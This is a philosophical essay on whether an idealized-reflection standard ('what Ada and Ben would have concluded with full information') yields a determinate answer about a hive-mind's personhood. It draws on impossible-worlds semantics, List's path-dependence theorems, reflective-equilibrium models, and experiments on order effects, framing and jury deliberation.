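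Nolan and others who reject orthodoxy, such as Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, add impossible worlds to the possible ones. In some impossible worlds, Hobbes can square the circle and everything else stays much as it was. In the closest of these worlds, the children know nothing about it, so it is false that they would have cared. On this view, the stewards would again get sensible answers in easy cases. In the closest impossible worlds where Ada and Ben have full information, they presumably still count the settlers, but not the river, as persons.

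The same problem arises with the hive, because Ada and Ben can have full information in one impossible world and say yes, and have it in another and say no. Once we allow impossible worlds, there are more worlds in which they have full information, and it is even less clear what would make one closer than another. Williamson suspects that our judgments of closeness here often reflect only the order in which we think of things. If an impossible antecedent implies both C and not-C, we accept whichever we think of first and then reject the other. So a steward who thinks first of Ada's generosity may feel sure that she would have accepted the hive, while a colleague who thinks first of her beliefs about memory may feel equally sure that she would have refused.

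Even if impossible worlds did give a single answer, Baker doubts that we should defer to it. He can see why a person should listen to a perfectly rational version of themselves. But he compares the authority of a version that is rational only by another world's standards to that of a foreign jurisdiction. The stewards might likewise doubt that they should defer to an Ada who reaches her verdict in a world where contradictions can be true.

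### When learning changes the thing in question

Even if full information is possible, it causes another problem. Suppose the stewards ask how carefully they should question strangers before letting them settle. A fully informed Ada would not question anybody, because she would already know who was dangerous. The stewards would be foolish to copy her. In 1978 Robert Shope named this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. We commit it when we explain something by what would be true if a condition held, when that condition would change the thing we wanted to explain.

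The fallacy could affect the main question too. Perhaps the only way to learn what it is like to share a memory is to join the hive. A fully informed Ada would then be a member, and the other members would remember her childhood and the day she signed the agreement. She would be judging a hive with a human in it, and deciding whether she herself was a person. If she said yes, the stewards would learn little about the hive waiting at the border.

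Railton's test is meant to avoid this problem, because it asks what A+ would want A to seek if A+ were in A's place. Ada-Plus doesn't need to question strangers, but she would want Ada to question them, because Ada can't tell which ones are dangerous. If Ada-Plus had joined the hive to learn about it, we could ask her what Ada should conclude about the hive as it was before that.

The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes a case where the problem returns. Suppose Ada's strongest wish is never to become less intelligent than she has been, and she would rather die than let that happen. Ada-Plus has the same wish. She would want to die if she were in Ada's position, because that would be an enormous decline for her. But Ada has not declined, so her wish gives her no reason to die.

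The post discusses two repairs. The first is to fix what the wish is about, so that Ada-Plus wants only to be no less intelligent than Ada actually is. The second is to have her reason on the hypothesis that she is, and always has been, in Ada's position. Either repair gets this case right. A commenter objects that the second would require Ada-Plus to set aside the knowledge that makes her advice worth having. The reply is that she can use the facts she knows while supposing that she doesn't know them, for instance by recommending a course on a subject she has already mastered.

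Shemmer thinks Railton's account has a different gap, because it doesn't say how the advisor should get from what she wants for herself to what she wants for the actual person. If she has developed a taste for fine wine, she shouldn't recommend expensive bottles to someone who can't taste the difference. Telling her to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means promoting the person's good, which the theory was supposed to define. Shemmer suggests that the advisor give only advice she could justify, at least in principle, to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. In his example, full information permits a religious conversion but doesn't require it, and the advisor happens to convert. It would be unreasonable for the actual person to convert merely because the advisor did. A similar limit would suit the stewards, who shouldn't count a change of heart in Ada-Plus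 that she couldn't have defended to Ben.

None of these repairs makes full information possible. Ada-Plus still has full information, so if nobody could have it, every statement about what she would advise is also a counterpossible.

### Less than full information

Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about her options, not to theories that require her to know only everything she is capable of knowing. Rosati herself describes ordinary good conditions, in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Ada and Ben could certainly have been in such conditions.

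But "everything she is capable of knowing" may not pick out one body of information. Suppose there are twelve long reports on the hive, and Ada could remember any ten of them but no more. She is capable of knowing what is in each report, but not what is in all twelve. The ten can be chosen in 66 ways, so there are 66 different states in which she has learned as much as she can. If she would accept the hive in all of them, the stewards have their answer. If the report on how the members quarrel would change her mind, the answer depends on whether she read it, which the condition leaves open. The order in which she reads the reports may also matter.

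Baker finds a similar problem with asking for an agent who is as close to perfect as possible. If knowing everything conflicts with deliberating, we could give up some of her knowledge, her ability to control her motives by reflecting on them, or the consistency between what she knows and how she reasons. The three resulting agents may give different advice, and Baker doubts that there is a scale on which one of them is closest to perfect. Removing even a little knowledge is difficult. Ada can't be ignorant only of the fact that she will say yes, because it follows from other facts, such as the state of her brain and the laws of nature. She would also have to be ignorant of some of those, or fail to draw a conclusion that she knows how to draw.

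A drafter could avoid most of this by naming the information, for example "the facts in the stewards' report on the newcomers". Ada and Ben could have read and understood such a report without becoming different people, so the condition could have been met. But the stewards would then choose which facts to include. If they left out that a member separated from the hive for a year begins to form memories of its own, Ada and Ben's conclusion would be the one they would have reached without knowing that.

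## Why might the order of reflection change its conclusion?

Suppose Ada reads all twelve reports on the hive and forgets nothing. We might expect her to reach the same conclusion whichever report she reads first, and we can prove this for one kind of thinker.

A Bayesian has a degree of confidence in every claim and changes it by conditioning on what she learns. When she learns E, her new confidence in any claim X is P(X & E) / P(E), where P is her confidence beforehand. If she then learns F, she repeats the calculation with her new figures, and her confidence in a hypothesis H becomes

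[P(H & F & E) / P(E)] ÷ [P(F & E) / P(E)] = P(H & E & F) / P(E & F).

E and F play the same role on the right-hand side, so learning F first would give the same result.

For example, let H be the hypothesis that one member of the hive can feel a pain that the others don't feel at the time. Ada starts out 50 per cent confident in H. One report describes a member flinching alone, which is three times as likely if H is true as if it is false. Another describes all the members limping after one of them was hurt, which is half as likely if H is true as if it is false, whatever the other report contains. If Ada reads about the flinching first, her confidence rises to 75 per cent and then falls to 60. If she reads about the limping first, it falls to 33 per cent and then rises to 60.

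Railton needed something like this result when he suggested that a series of small changes in belief might lead to a definite A+, if their order makes no difference. But people aren't much like Bayesians. They often keep a conclusion once they reach it, and judge new information by whether it fits. Experience also changes what they value. If Ada lives with the hive for a month before she reads about its feuds, she may be too fond of the members to hold the feuds against them, but if she reads about the feuds first, she may never visit. People also have limited attention, so by the time Ada decides, she may not remember the first reports well.

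### Keeping what one has accepted

Suppose Ada is inclined to accept each of these claims when she considers it by itself:

- Hive members feel.
- Whatever feels is a person.
- Hive members are not persons.

The three claims can't all be true, but Ada hasn't noticed because she has never thought about them together. She now considers them one at a time, in one of six possible orders, accepting each claim that is consistent with those she has already accepted and rejecting the rest.

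| Order | Claim she rejects | Are the members persons? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling, principle, personhood | Hive members are not persons | Yes |
| Principle, feeling, personhood | Hive members are not persons | Yes |
| Feeling, personhood, principle | Whatever feels is a person | No |
| Personhood, feeling, principle | Whatever feels is a person | No |
| Principle, personhood, feeling | Hive members feel | No |
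| Personhood, principle, feeling | Hive members feel | No |

Ada concludes that the members are persons if she considers personhood last, as she does in two of the six possible orders, and otherwise concludes that they are not. Her inclinations are the same in all six orders, and she makes no logical mistake in any of them. The stewards shouldn't infer that she had a two-thirds chance of saying no, since nothing makes the six orders equally likely.

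In the last two rows, Ada decides that hive members don't feel because she has already accepted claims that imply it. This is a bad way to find out whether something feels, and Ada couldn't make this mistake if full information included the fact that they do feel. But the order still matters even if she knows from the start that the members feel. She then says yes in the three orders where she considers the principle before personhood, and no in the other three.

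### When the order makes a difference

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2004) shows exactly when such decisions depend on their order. In the model, a person has an inclination towards each proposition, which is the verdict they would give if they considered it alone. They take up the propositions one at a time. If the propositions they have already accepted imply the new one or its negation, they accept whichever is implied. Otherwise they follow their inclination.

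List proved that two orders can lead to opposite verdicts on a proposition if and only if the person is inclined to accept one consistent set of claims that implies the proposition and another consistent set that implies its negation. Ada's inclinations meet this condition because "Hive members feel" and "whatever feels is a person" together imply that the members are persons, and her third claim is that they are not.

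List's 2002 working paper of the same title gives an example closer to ordinary political argument. A man is inclined to accept that young people should be free to plan their own lives after school, and that if they should, compulsory national service isn't justifiable. He is also inclined to accept that national service reduces crime, and that if it does, it is justifiable. If he starts with freedom, he concludes that national service isn't justifiable, and later has to deny that reducing crime would justify it. If he starts with crime, he concludes that it is justifiable, and later has to deny that young people should be free to plan their own lives.

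A person with consistent inclinations can't reach opposite verdicts in this way, but the order may still determine whether they reach any verdict. Suppose Ada is inclined to accept that hive members feel and that whatever feels is a person, but has no inclination either way about whether hive members are persons. If she considers their personhood last, she accepts that they are persons, because it follows from what she has already accepted. If she considers it first, she hasn't yet accepted anything that settles it, so she leaves it open. In List's model she considers each proposition only once, so she never returns to it.

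List points out that a sufficiently rational individual is immune to this problem, but Ada can't rely on reflection to make her immune. She has to start reflecting with the inclinations she actually has. If they are inconsistent, she must remove the inconsistency somehow, and the order matters at that step.

A better objection is that nobody has to keep whatever they accepted first. List thinks the rule makes most sense where earlier decisions have authority, as legal precedents do, or where reversing a decision would cause problems. Neither applies when Ada thinks in private. But if she always kept the newest claim and revised the older ones, order would still matter. The two orders that leave personhood to last would now end in "no", because "hive members are not persons" would be the newest claim. In the other four, she would have to give up one of the two earlier claims, and this new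 rule doesn't determine which.

List also allows the order to represent how much weight a person gives each claim, rather than when they think of it. This could give the stewards an answer. If Ada is surest that the members feel, less sure of the principle and least sure that the members aren't persons, she has one natural order to follow, and it ends in "yes". The difficulty returns if she is equally sure of the principle and that the members aren't persons, or if nothing about her settles which she is surer of.

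### Two signatories

The clause is about a conclusion that Ada and Ben would have reached together, and groups can have this problem even if each member is consistent. List illustrates this with a government of three. Two members support more spending on education, two support more on health care and two support more on defence, with a different pair each time. All three oppose higher taxes, and all agree that the government can't increase all three kinds of spending without raising taxes.

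If the voters decide on taxes first, they reject the increase. They then approve more money for education and health care, but must refuse more for defence. If they decide on spending first, they approve all three increases and must then raise taxes, even though every voter opposed doing so.

Order can also matter under rules other than majority voting. List considered rules that derive a group's view of each proposition from its members' views of that proposition, in the same way for every proposition. He proved that no such rule can guarantee that order won't matter if it treats the members equally, settles every question and works for any consistent views they may hold. The proof covers groups of two or more, including Ada and Ben. If they accepted only what they both accept, the order would make no difference, so long as each had consistent views and drew all the consequences. But they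 would reach no joint conclusion whenever they disagreed.

As List observes, these results give a good deal of power to whoever chooses the order. A steward who wanted to deny the hive the region could begin the reconstruction of Ada's reflection by asking whether she would have called the hive's members persons. The record would contain only her own inclinations and valid inferences from them.

### Orders that she would have followed

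There may be a fact about what Ada would have concluded even if two orders lead to opposite verdicts, because she might never have followed one of them. Gold and List (2004) draw this distinction in *Framing as Path Dependence* to explain framing effects, in which people choose differently when someone describes the same options in different words. A framing effect requires that two orders lead to opposite decisions and that the two descriptions actually lead the person to take up the relevant claims in those orders.

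Gold and List's main example is a well-known experiment about a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody acts. One vaccination programme will certainly save exactly 200. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people prefer the certain programme when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. Gold and List suggest that people are inclined to accept two principles. The first is that it isn't worth risking that nobody will be saved, which favours the certain programme. The second is that it is unacceptable to condemn some people to certain death, which favours the gamble. When people hear about lives saved, they think of the first principle and reach a decision before they think of the second.

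This explanation combines limited attention with commitment to earlier conclusions. People stop reflecting once they have an answer, so they may never notice that they also hold a principle that conflicts with it. If they did consider that principle later, those who keep their earlier conclusions would reject the principle.

The order of reflection could also explain the opposite conclusions that Ada and Ben reach in w1 and w2, which are equally close worlds. Over dinner, the trader might begin with a member who burned its hand and screamed, so that Ada thinks first about feeling, then about what feeling implies, and only then about whether the members are persons. The letter might open with the question of whether creatures that share a single memory could possibly be persons. But if anyone who told Ada about the hive would have started with the burned hand, and so led her through the first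 order, the second order would be merely possible and the stewards could ignore it.

When we use the model, we also take some counterfactuals for granted. As Gold and List note, to say that someone is inclined towards a claim is to say what they would judge if they considered it by itself. We can use the model to work out where Ada's reflection would have ended only if there is already a fact about how she would have responded to each claim.

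### Considering everything together

Philosophers who recommend reflection usually allow a person to revise whatever she accepted first. In reflective equilibrium, a person's judgments and principles fit together because she has adjusted each to the other. Ada could look at all three of her claims, see that they conflict, and give up the one she minds losing least. If she considers everything together, it is harder to see how order could affect the result.

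Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned this process into a computer model. An agent has a set of commitments, C, and a theory, T, consisting of principles that are meant to explain them. The agent started with commitments C<sub>0</sub>. The model gives each combination of commitments and theory a score:

Z = α<sub>A</sub> × account(C, T) + α<sub>S</sub> × systematicity(T) + α<sub>F</sub> × faithfulness(C, C<sub>0</sub>)

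"Account" measures how well the theory fits the commitments, "systematicity" how much the theory implies for the number of principles it uses, and "faithfulness" how far the agent has kept its original commitments. The weights α add up to 1. The agent chooses the theory that scores best with its current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change.

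One of Beisbart and colleagues' examples has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5, and the negation of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7, and the negation of 4. The agent starts out committed to sentences 3 to 7. If it adopts sentence 1 as its principle, it can explain 3, 4 and 5 but has to give up 6. If it adopts sentence 2, it can explain 5, 6 and 7 but has to give up 4. The situation is symmetrical, so there are two best end states with opposite verdicts on 4 and on 6, and the program picks between them at random. When Beisbart and colleagues replaced the starting commitment to 6 with a commitment to its negation, the tie disappeared and the program chose sentence 1 as the principle.

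Ada would be in the tied position if "whatever feels is a person" and "every person has memories of their own" explained her other judgments equally well. She could consider everything at once and still have two equally good conclusions. If she had started with one more judgment supporting either principle, she might have had only one.

In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) used the same model to find out how often this happens. He generated 13,000 random networks of arguments, each connecting seven sentences and their negations, and ran the model on each from two random sets of starting commitments. A full equilibrium is a state with the best possible score in which the theory explains all the commitments and implies nothing else. Of the 26,000 setups, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 10,440 (about 77 per cent) had only one, while in the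 rest the same starting point could lead to more than one.

The order in which agents consider particular sentences doesn't affect these figures, because the program compares whole theories and whole sets of commitments. Only ties produce different results from the same start. Because of ties, almost a quarter of the setups that reached full equilibrium had several possible conclusions, even though the agents had no limits on their attention. We can't infer from this how likely Ada is to have several, since her beliefs aren't a random network. Freivogel expects ties to be more of a problem in realistic cases, where there may be more than a hundred relevant sentences and no exact scores to compare.

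Different starting points make agreement much rarer. Freivogel found 2,444 pairs of starting points in which each point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and only 648 of these pairs, about 27 per cent, reached the same equilibrium. Ada and Ben should be more likely than that to agree, because they were friends who presumably agreed about a lot already, and agents in the model that started closer together tended to finish closer together.

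Still, reflection in the model rules out a great deal. Freivogel took 30 networks and ran each from all 2,186 possible sets of starting commitments. In a typical network, about 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only about 22 different equilibria. He concludes that reflective equilibrium doesn't allow "anything goes", at least for whole sets of commitments. The stewards may find this less reassuring, because they care about a single sentence. In all 30 networks, every sentence belonged to some equilibrium, and so did its negation.

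A person also could not compare every possible theory. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) tests variants of the model, including some in which the agent changes only one sentence at a time. Those agents were less likely to stop at a state with the best possible score, and their success rate fell as the number of sentences grew. An agent that considers only small changes may stop when none of them is an improvement, even if a larger change would have been better.

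### One case at a time

People also don't usually start with all the cases in front of them. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models agents who meet cases one by one, as philosophers do when they think up new thought experiments. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. An agent's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the maximum number of features in which another case can differ and still fall under the rule. Some cases also come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them.

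When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can drop the intuition, change the central case, change the tolerance or postpone the case, but it can't reverse a verdict it has already given.

The order in which an agent considers cases could change which ones it accepts. Suppose an agent's central case is YYYY, its rule allows a difference of one feature, and it deals with conflicts by changing the central case if it can. It has intuitions in favour of accepting both YYNN and NNYY. If it meets YYNN first, it can change its central case to YYYN and accept YYNN. It can't then also accept NNYY, because YYNN and NNYY differ in all four features, and no central case is within one feature of both. If it meets NNYY first, it will accept NNYY and have to reject YYNN.

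Agents can also diverge when they meet the same cases in the same order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter describe an agent with the central case YYYN that wants to accept NYYY. It can do so by changing its central case to either NYYN or YYYY, and both changes are equally small. The two resulting rules give different verdicts on YYYY, and the agent's later revisions have to respect whichever verdict it gives.

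Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the model with communities of ten agents who reflected separately. They guaranteed that each agent would reach an equilibrium, but found it surprisingly difficult to get the whole community to converge on a small number of equilibria. Giving the agents the same starting rule, the same intuitions or the same way of handling conflicts helped, but agents could diverge even with extensive support.

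They argue that real people should find it no easier to reach an equilibrium, because the model's simplifications favour success. This is convincing about whether someone reaches an equilibrium at all, but less so about the influence of order, because the ban on reversing verdicts preserves the effects of whichever case came first. An agent who could go back to YYNN after meeting NNYY might weigh the two cases together and reach the same conclusion in either order. Ada and Ben could have gone back over their earlier verdicts. The model is a better guide to what happens if they had reasons not to, for example because they had already admitted newcomers based on those verdicts.

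### The same facts, presented differently

So far Ada's inclinations have stayed the same while the order varied, but the way she learns something may also change them. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing people's desires by repeatedly and vividly confronting them with the relevant information. Velleman (1988) objected in *Brandt's Definition of Good* that we can represent the same facts in different ways, which may move us differently.

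Suppose one report explains the hive's memory with a diagram of signals passing between bodies, and another describes a child waking in terror from something that happened to another child. Both are accurate, and both could be as vivid as anyone likes. The diagram may make the members look like parts of a machine, while the story may make them look like a family. A fully informed Ada would have seen both, but she would have had to see one first. The story may seem sentimental if she has just understood the diagram, or the diagram heartless if she has just read the story. Don Loeb raised a similar objection to full-information theories in the 1990s, arguing that what a person ends up wanting may depend on how they receive the information.

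Velleman's and Loeb's objections are strongest against theories about desires, because being moved is part of wanting something. The stewards are asking for a judgment instead, so Ada could try to discount the effect of a well-told story. But it is hard to say how far she should discount it, because being moved by what happens to a creature may be part of recognizing it as a person.

In 1982, Mark Wilson gave an example in which the order of people's experiences affects their judgments. Some islanders have a word for birds and have never seen an aeroplane. If they first see one flying overhead, they call it a bird, and from then on their word covers aeroplanes. If they first find one that has crashed in the jungle, they don't call it a bird, and their word never comes to cover aeroplanes. In either case, they think they are using the word as they always have.

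The islanders' inclinations may have been consistent, and they could learn everything about aeroplanes without changing how they use the word. This doesn't contradict List's theorem, which assumes that people's inclinations are fixed before they start. The islanders had no settled inclination about aeroplanes until they met one, and the inclination they then formed depended on how they met it.

How Ada applies the word "person" may depend on what she sees first. If a single member of the hive came to her door, hungry and talkative, she might readily call it a person. If she first saw all forty bodies at work, each remembering what the others had done, she might decide that the hive was one person with forty bodies. She could later learn the same facts either way, and in both cases think she was only using the word as she always had.

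But if she had full information, she would also know this about herself. She might then withdraw her verdict and call the members a borderline case, as an islander might after hearing how the word could have developed. Or she might stand by her verdict, like someone who keeps believing in their religion while knowing they would have had a different one if they had grown up elsewhere.

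## Do people who reflect on the same question reach the same conclusion?

Nobody can run Ada and Ben's reflection twice, but researchers can do something similar with living people by giving them the same dilemmas in randomly assigned orders. If two groups who saw different orders then answer differently, the order must have changed some people's answers. Researchers can also put one question to several panels, but differences between panels are harder to interpret because each panel contains different people. If a panel in one town favours windfarms and a panel in another opposes them, each person may still have had only one conclusion they could have reached. The results are a problem for the clause only if Ada and Ben themselves could have reached either conclusion.

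### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order of moral questions affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, even though philosophers reflect on such questions for a living. In two of the well-known cases they used, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person. In Push, you can save the five only by pushing someone into its path. People tend to condemn pushing in either order, but they tend to accept flipping the switch if they see Switch first and to condemn it if they see Push first.

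Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a larger experiment, reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, moving from the good side of the scale to the bad side. Push moved much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. When Switch came first, 24 per cent of participants rated the two actions the same, compared with 45 per cent when Push came first.

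Each participant saw only one order, so we can only estimate a range for how many would have answered differently in the other. If 24 per cent would rate the cases equally in one order and 45 per cent in the other, then at least 21 per cent would change their answer on whether the cases are equally bad, and as many as 69 per cent would if nobody rated them equally in both orders. The rest would give the same answer in either order, but we can't tell from the experiment who they are. Even if the stewards knew that Ada was just like these academics, they wouldn't know whether her answer would depend on the order.

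Wording had a larger effect than order. Participants chose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone, as in the vaccination example that Gold and List discuss. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the first such question described deaths, and 32 per cent when it described lives saved. So at least 47 per cent would have chosen differently if the question had described the same outcomes the other way. Preferences were closer to an even split after participants had answered a similar question with the opposite wording, so seeing both descriptions seems to have weakened the effect of each.

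Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first boxcar case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the other participants. Reflection changed their answers, since 39 per cent of them rated the two boxcar cases equally, compared with 54 per cent of the others. But it did not reduce the effect of order or wording, although the experiment was large enough to detect even a small reduction. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion, or expertise on these very problems, were no less susceptible to these effects.

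*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Daily Nous, 2021) reports that other researchers have since confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgments. It is less clear whether order also affects the principles they accept. According to the doctrine of double effect, killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing someone as a side effect. This would explain why Push is worse than Switch, so people who rate the two cases differently have a reason to accept the doctrine. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) gives the figures from the first experiment, which the table compares with the later result.

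| Philosophers who accepted the doctrine | After an order that encourages different ratings | After an order that encourages equal ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, order of one pair of cases | 62% | 46% |
| 2012, order of two pairs | 70% | 28% |
| 2012, order of two pairs, ethics specialists with PhDs | 62% | 29% |
| 2015, order of one pair | 59% | 62% |

The 2012 figures are striking because every philosopher had seen all the cases before answering the question about the doctrine, so they had the same information in a different order. But the effect of the first pair disappeared in 2015. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the later experiment differed in several ways, and that only 66 philosophers took it in conditions close to the original, too few for a fair comparison. They did find that the choice of cases affected philosophers' views of another principle, about harming people face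 to face. For now, there is good evidence that order changes judgments about cases, but only mixed evidence that it changes judgments about principles.

None of these findings involved more than a few minutes' thought. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, defends the usual methods of ethics against them, partly by questioning what expertise with thought experiments requires. Schwitzgebel and Cushman would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the boxcar cases famous, to change her view depending on the order in which she saw the cases. In a comment below his post, Schwitzgebel adds that they took a preliminary look at published papers on the problem and saw no strong relationship between the order in which a paper presents the cases and its author's final view. This is weak evidence, since an author can rearrange the cases after making up their mind, but it is about people who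 had thought about the problem for months or years.

### How one case changes a principle

Ada might also reach a different conclusion because she thinks of a case she could easily have missed. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested how much one case can change a moral belief. Participants judged six short stories. For some participants, the last story was Transplant, in which a doctor could kill one person and use the organs to save five. Almost everyone thinks this is wrong. Participants then rated how much they agreed that, in matters of life and death, people should do whatever is necessary to save the most lives.

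Those who had just read Transplant agreed with the principle less than those who had not, by about 0.8 of a standard deviation. Six hours later the difference was still about 0.6. The second experiment gave similar results. In that experiment, the researchers also waited until hours after some people had read the stories to ask them about the principle for the first time. Among these people, a randomly chosen person who hadn't read Transplant had a 67 per cent chance of agreeing with the principle more than a randomly chosen person who had. So reading Transplant had some effect even on people who had no immediate reason to compare it with the principle.

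Only 67 of the 195 participants in the first experiment, and 120 of the 373 in the second, came back for part two. Horne and colleagues found no reliable difference between the early ratings of those who returned and those who didn't. Some people may also not have realized that "whatever means necessary" included killing an innocent person. If so, Transplant would have changed how they understood the sentence, rather than what they believed. Horne and colleagues recognize that people may have read the sentence in this weaker way, though they think its reference to life and death makes that less likely.

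Two people could reach different conclusions because only one of them thought of a particular case. But if everybody considers Transplant, and nearly everybody judges it the same way, it should move them in the same direction. Full information would help people agree, because it would include the cases they overlook. It would help less with a case like Switch, where people's judgment depends on what they have just been thinking about.

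### Juries that agree about conduct but not about money

In the United States, juries often decide how much a defendant must pay in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than to compensate. In 2000, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman published a study of about 500 mock juries, in which many juries considered the same case. When the juries rated how severely a defendant deserved punishment, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones. When they set a sum of money, deliberation raised the amounts and made them harder to predict.

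*Punitive Damages* (2002), a book by Sunstein and four colleagues, brings together experiments with more than 600 mock juries and 8,000 citizens. Juries tended to agree in their moral judgments of the defendant's conduct but awarded erratic sums. Feigenson's review of the book, *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, lists among its main findings that deliberation made the awards larger and more varied.

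Both results could be true, because two jurors may agree that one company behaved worse than another, and even that its conduct was "very bad", while one thinks this deserves $50,000 and the other $5 million. Dollar amounts have no upper limit and no agreed reference point. The plaintiff's request can serve as a reference point, and the amount requested did influence the juries.

Similarly, Ada and Ben might always have ranked the settlers' claim to be persons above the hive's, and the hive's above the river's. The stewards couldn't tell from this ranking whether the hive counts as a person, because they would also need to know how strong a claim must be to qualify. A yes-or-no verdict is less open-ended than a sum of money, so it may vary less. But if Ada and Ben had no settled cut-off, they could have agreed completely about what the hive is like and still given either answer.

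The stewards can't avoid the problem by choosing more experienced decision-makers. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) finds that most judges decide similar cases the same way 60 to 80 per cent of the time, while two different judges agree only about half the time. Some of the differences may have been justified, since the cases weren't identical, but that can't easily explain why judges agreed with themselves more than with each other. Much of the variation seems to depend on who is deciding, and the clause at least specifies whose conclusion counts.

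*Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) describes the closest that researchers have come to running one group's reflection twice. They brought the same online jury back together to consider similar cases, and changed the names that members saw for each other so that nobody knew they had deliberated together before. Juries were as consistent as individuals, although the researchers had expected chance remarks early in a discussion to lead the same jury to different decisions.

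This is the best evidence so far that a group can reach the same conclusion when it starts over. But part of the explanation is that discussion strengthened whatever view most members held at the beginning. A jury that starts with the same majority each time will tend to give the same verdict, whether or not its members learn anything from the discussion. Two people like Ada and Ben have no majority view for discussion to strengthen unless they already agree.

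The instructions people are given also affect what they conclude. In *Jury Decision Making*, Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001) reviewed 206 studies of real and mock juries that deliberated. They found that several things consistently affected decisions, including the definitions of key legal terms, the verdicts a jury could choose from and the structure of the trial. A steward who asks whether Ada and Ben would have said "person" or "not a person" may therefore get a different result from one who also allows "borderline case".

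### The same question in different towns

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, by Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, describes an experiment in two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Just over 60 people discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. By the end, members of each group agreed with each other more, but the two cities were further apart.

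People in Boulder converged on one answer while people in Colorado Springs converged on the opposite one. A participant in Boulder who saw only their own group converging might have concluded that reflection was leading them to the answer. So if Ada and Ben talk only to each other and end up agreeing, this doesn't show that they would have reached that conclusion in different company.

The groups in Colorado started with different views, so it is less surprising that they also finished with different ones. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, tried to make the procedure as uniform as possible. They held three two-day citizens' juries in Scotland on the principles that should govern windfarm development, with the same timetable and facilitators each time. Each jury heard five witnesses, though two were different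 for the Coldstream jury. The table shows the average opinion of wind power in each jury, on a scale from −12 (most negative) to 12 (most positive).

| Jury | Local windfarm | Start | After the evidence | After a break of 2–3 weeks | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream (15 people) | None planned | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Helensburgh (14 people) | Under consideration | 0.4 | −6.6 | −6.4 | −8.2 |
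| Aberfeldy (18 people) | Large one operating | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

The gap between the most and least favourable juries grew from about 4 points to more than 10. Most of the change in Helensburgh came on the first day, when the jury was hearing evidence. The Aberfeldy jury heard the same five witnesses and hardly changed. Only Helensburgh's final list of principles left out public involvement in decisions.

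We can't tell from this how much the result would vary if we reran one of the juries. The juries were small, and the researchers could not assign people to towns at random. Helensburgh's jury had ten men and four women, while two-thirds of Aberfeldy's were women. People who expect a windfarm nearby also have different stakes from people who already live near one. But the result counts against the idea that people who receive the same evidence will draw closer together. Thompson and colleagues note that most earlier studies looked at a single panel, so nobody knew whether another sample of citizens would have reached similar opinions.

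A deliberative poll tries to avoid the conditions in Boulder by bringing together people with different views and giving them balanced information. Colorado Politics (2026) describes one that the political scientist James Fishkin discusses in a recent book. Among Republicans, support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Many had worried that these immigrants paid no taxes and might be a source of crime, but learned in the discussions that they pay significant taxes and have low crime rates.

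This result is encouraging for anyone who thinks that people disagree mainly because they lack information. It shows that people will give up a view held by their own side, so deliberation need not make them more extreme. But although the discussion brought these Republicans closer to their opponents, it left them agreeing less with each other: four in five shared a view at the start, and by the end they were split 40 to 60. The result also doesn't show that a second sample, with different discussions, would have ended at 40 per cent.

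### Would more time and information bring people together?

An experimenter can double the time people spend on a question, or give them a day of evidence and a day of discussion, but can't give them everything relevant to read and a lifetime to think about it. To apply these studies to Ada and Ben, we have to guess how the results would change if people learned and reflected much more.

An optimist can point out that full information would remove the causes of several of these differences. The Republicans had been wrong about taxes. Some of Horne and colleagues' participants had not thought of Transplant, and people who had seen only one description of a choice were more influenced by it than people who had seen both. On this view, order and wording matter in experiments because people have only a minute or two to think. With enough time, they would notice that they were treating the same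 outcomes differently and correct it.

A pessimist can answer that people in these studies had more time and information and often still didn't converge. Extra time didn't reduce the effect of order, and the Scottish juries were further apart after a day of evidence. Philosophers have argued about the doctrine of double effect for decades, and in the 2015 experiment they split about 60 to 40 in favour of it. Philosophers who were familiar with framing effects also showed them as strongly as anyone, so knowing about a bias isn't enough to remove it.

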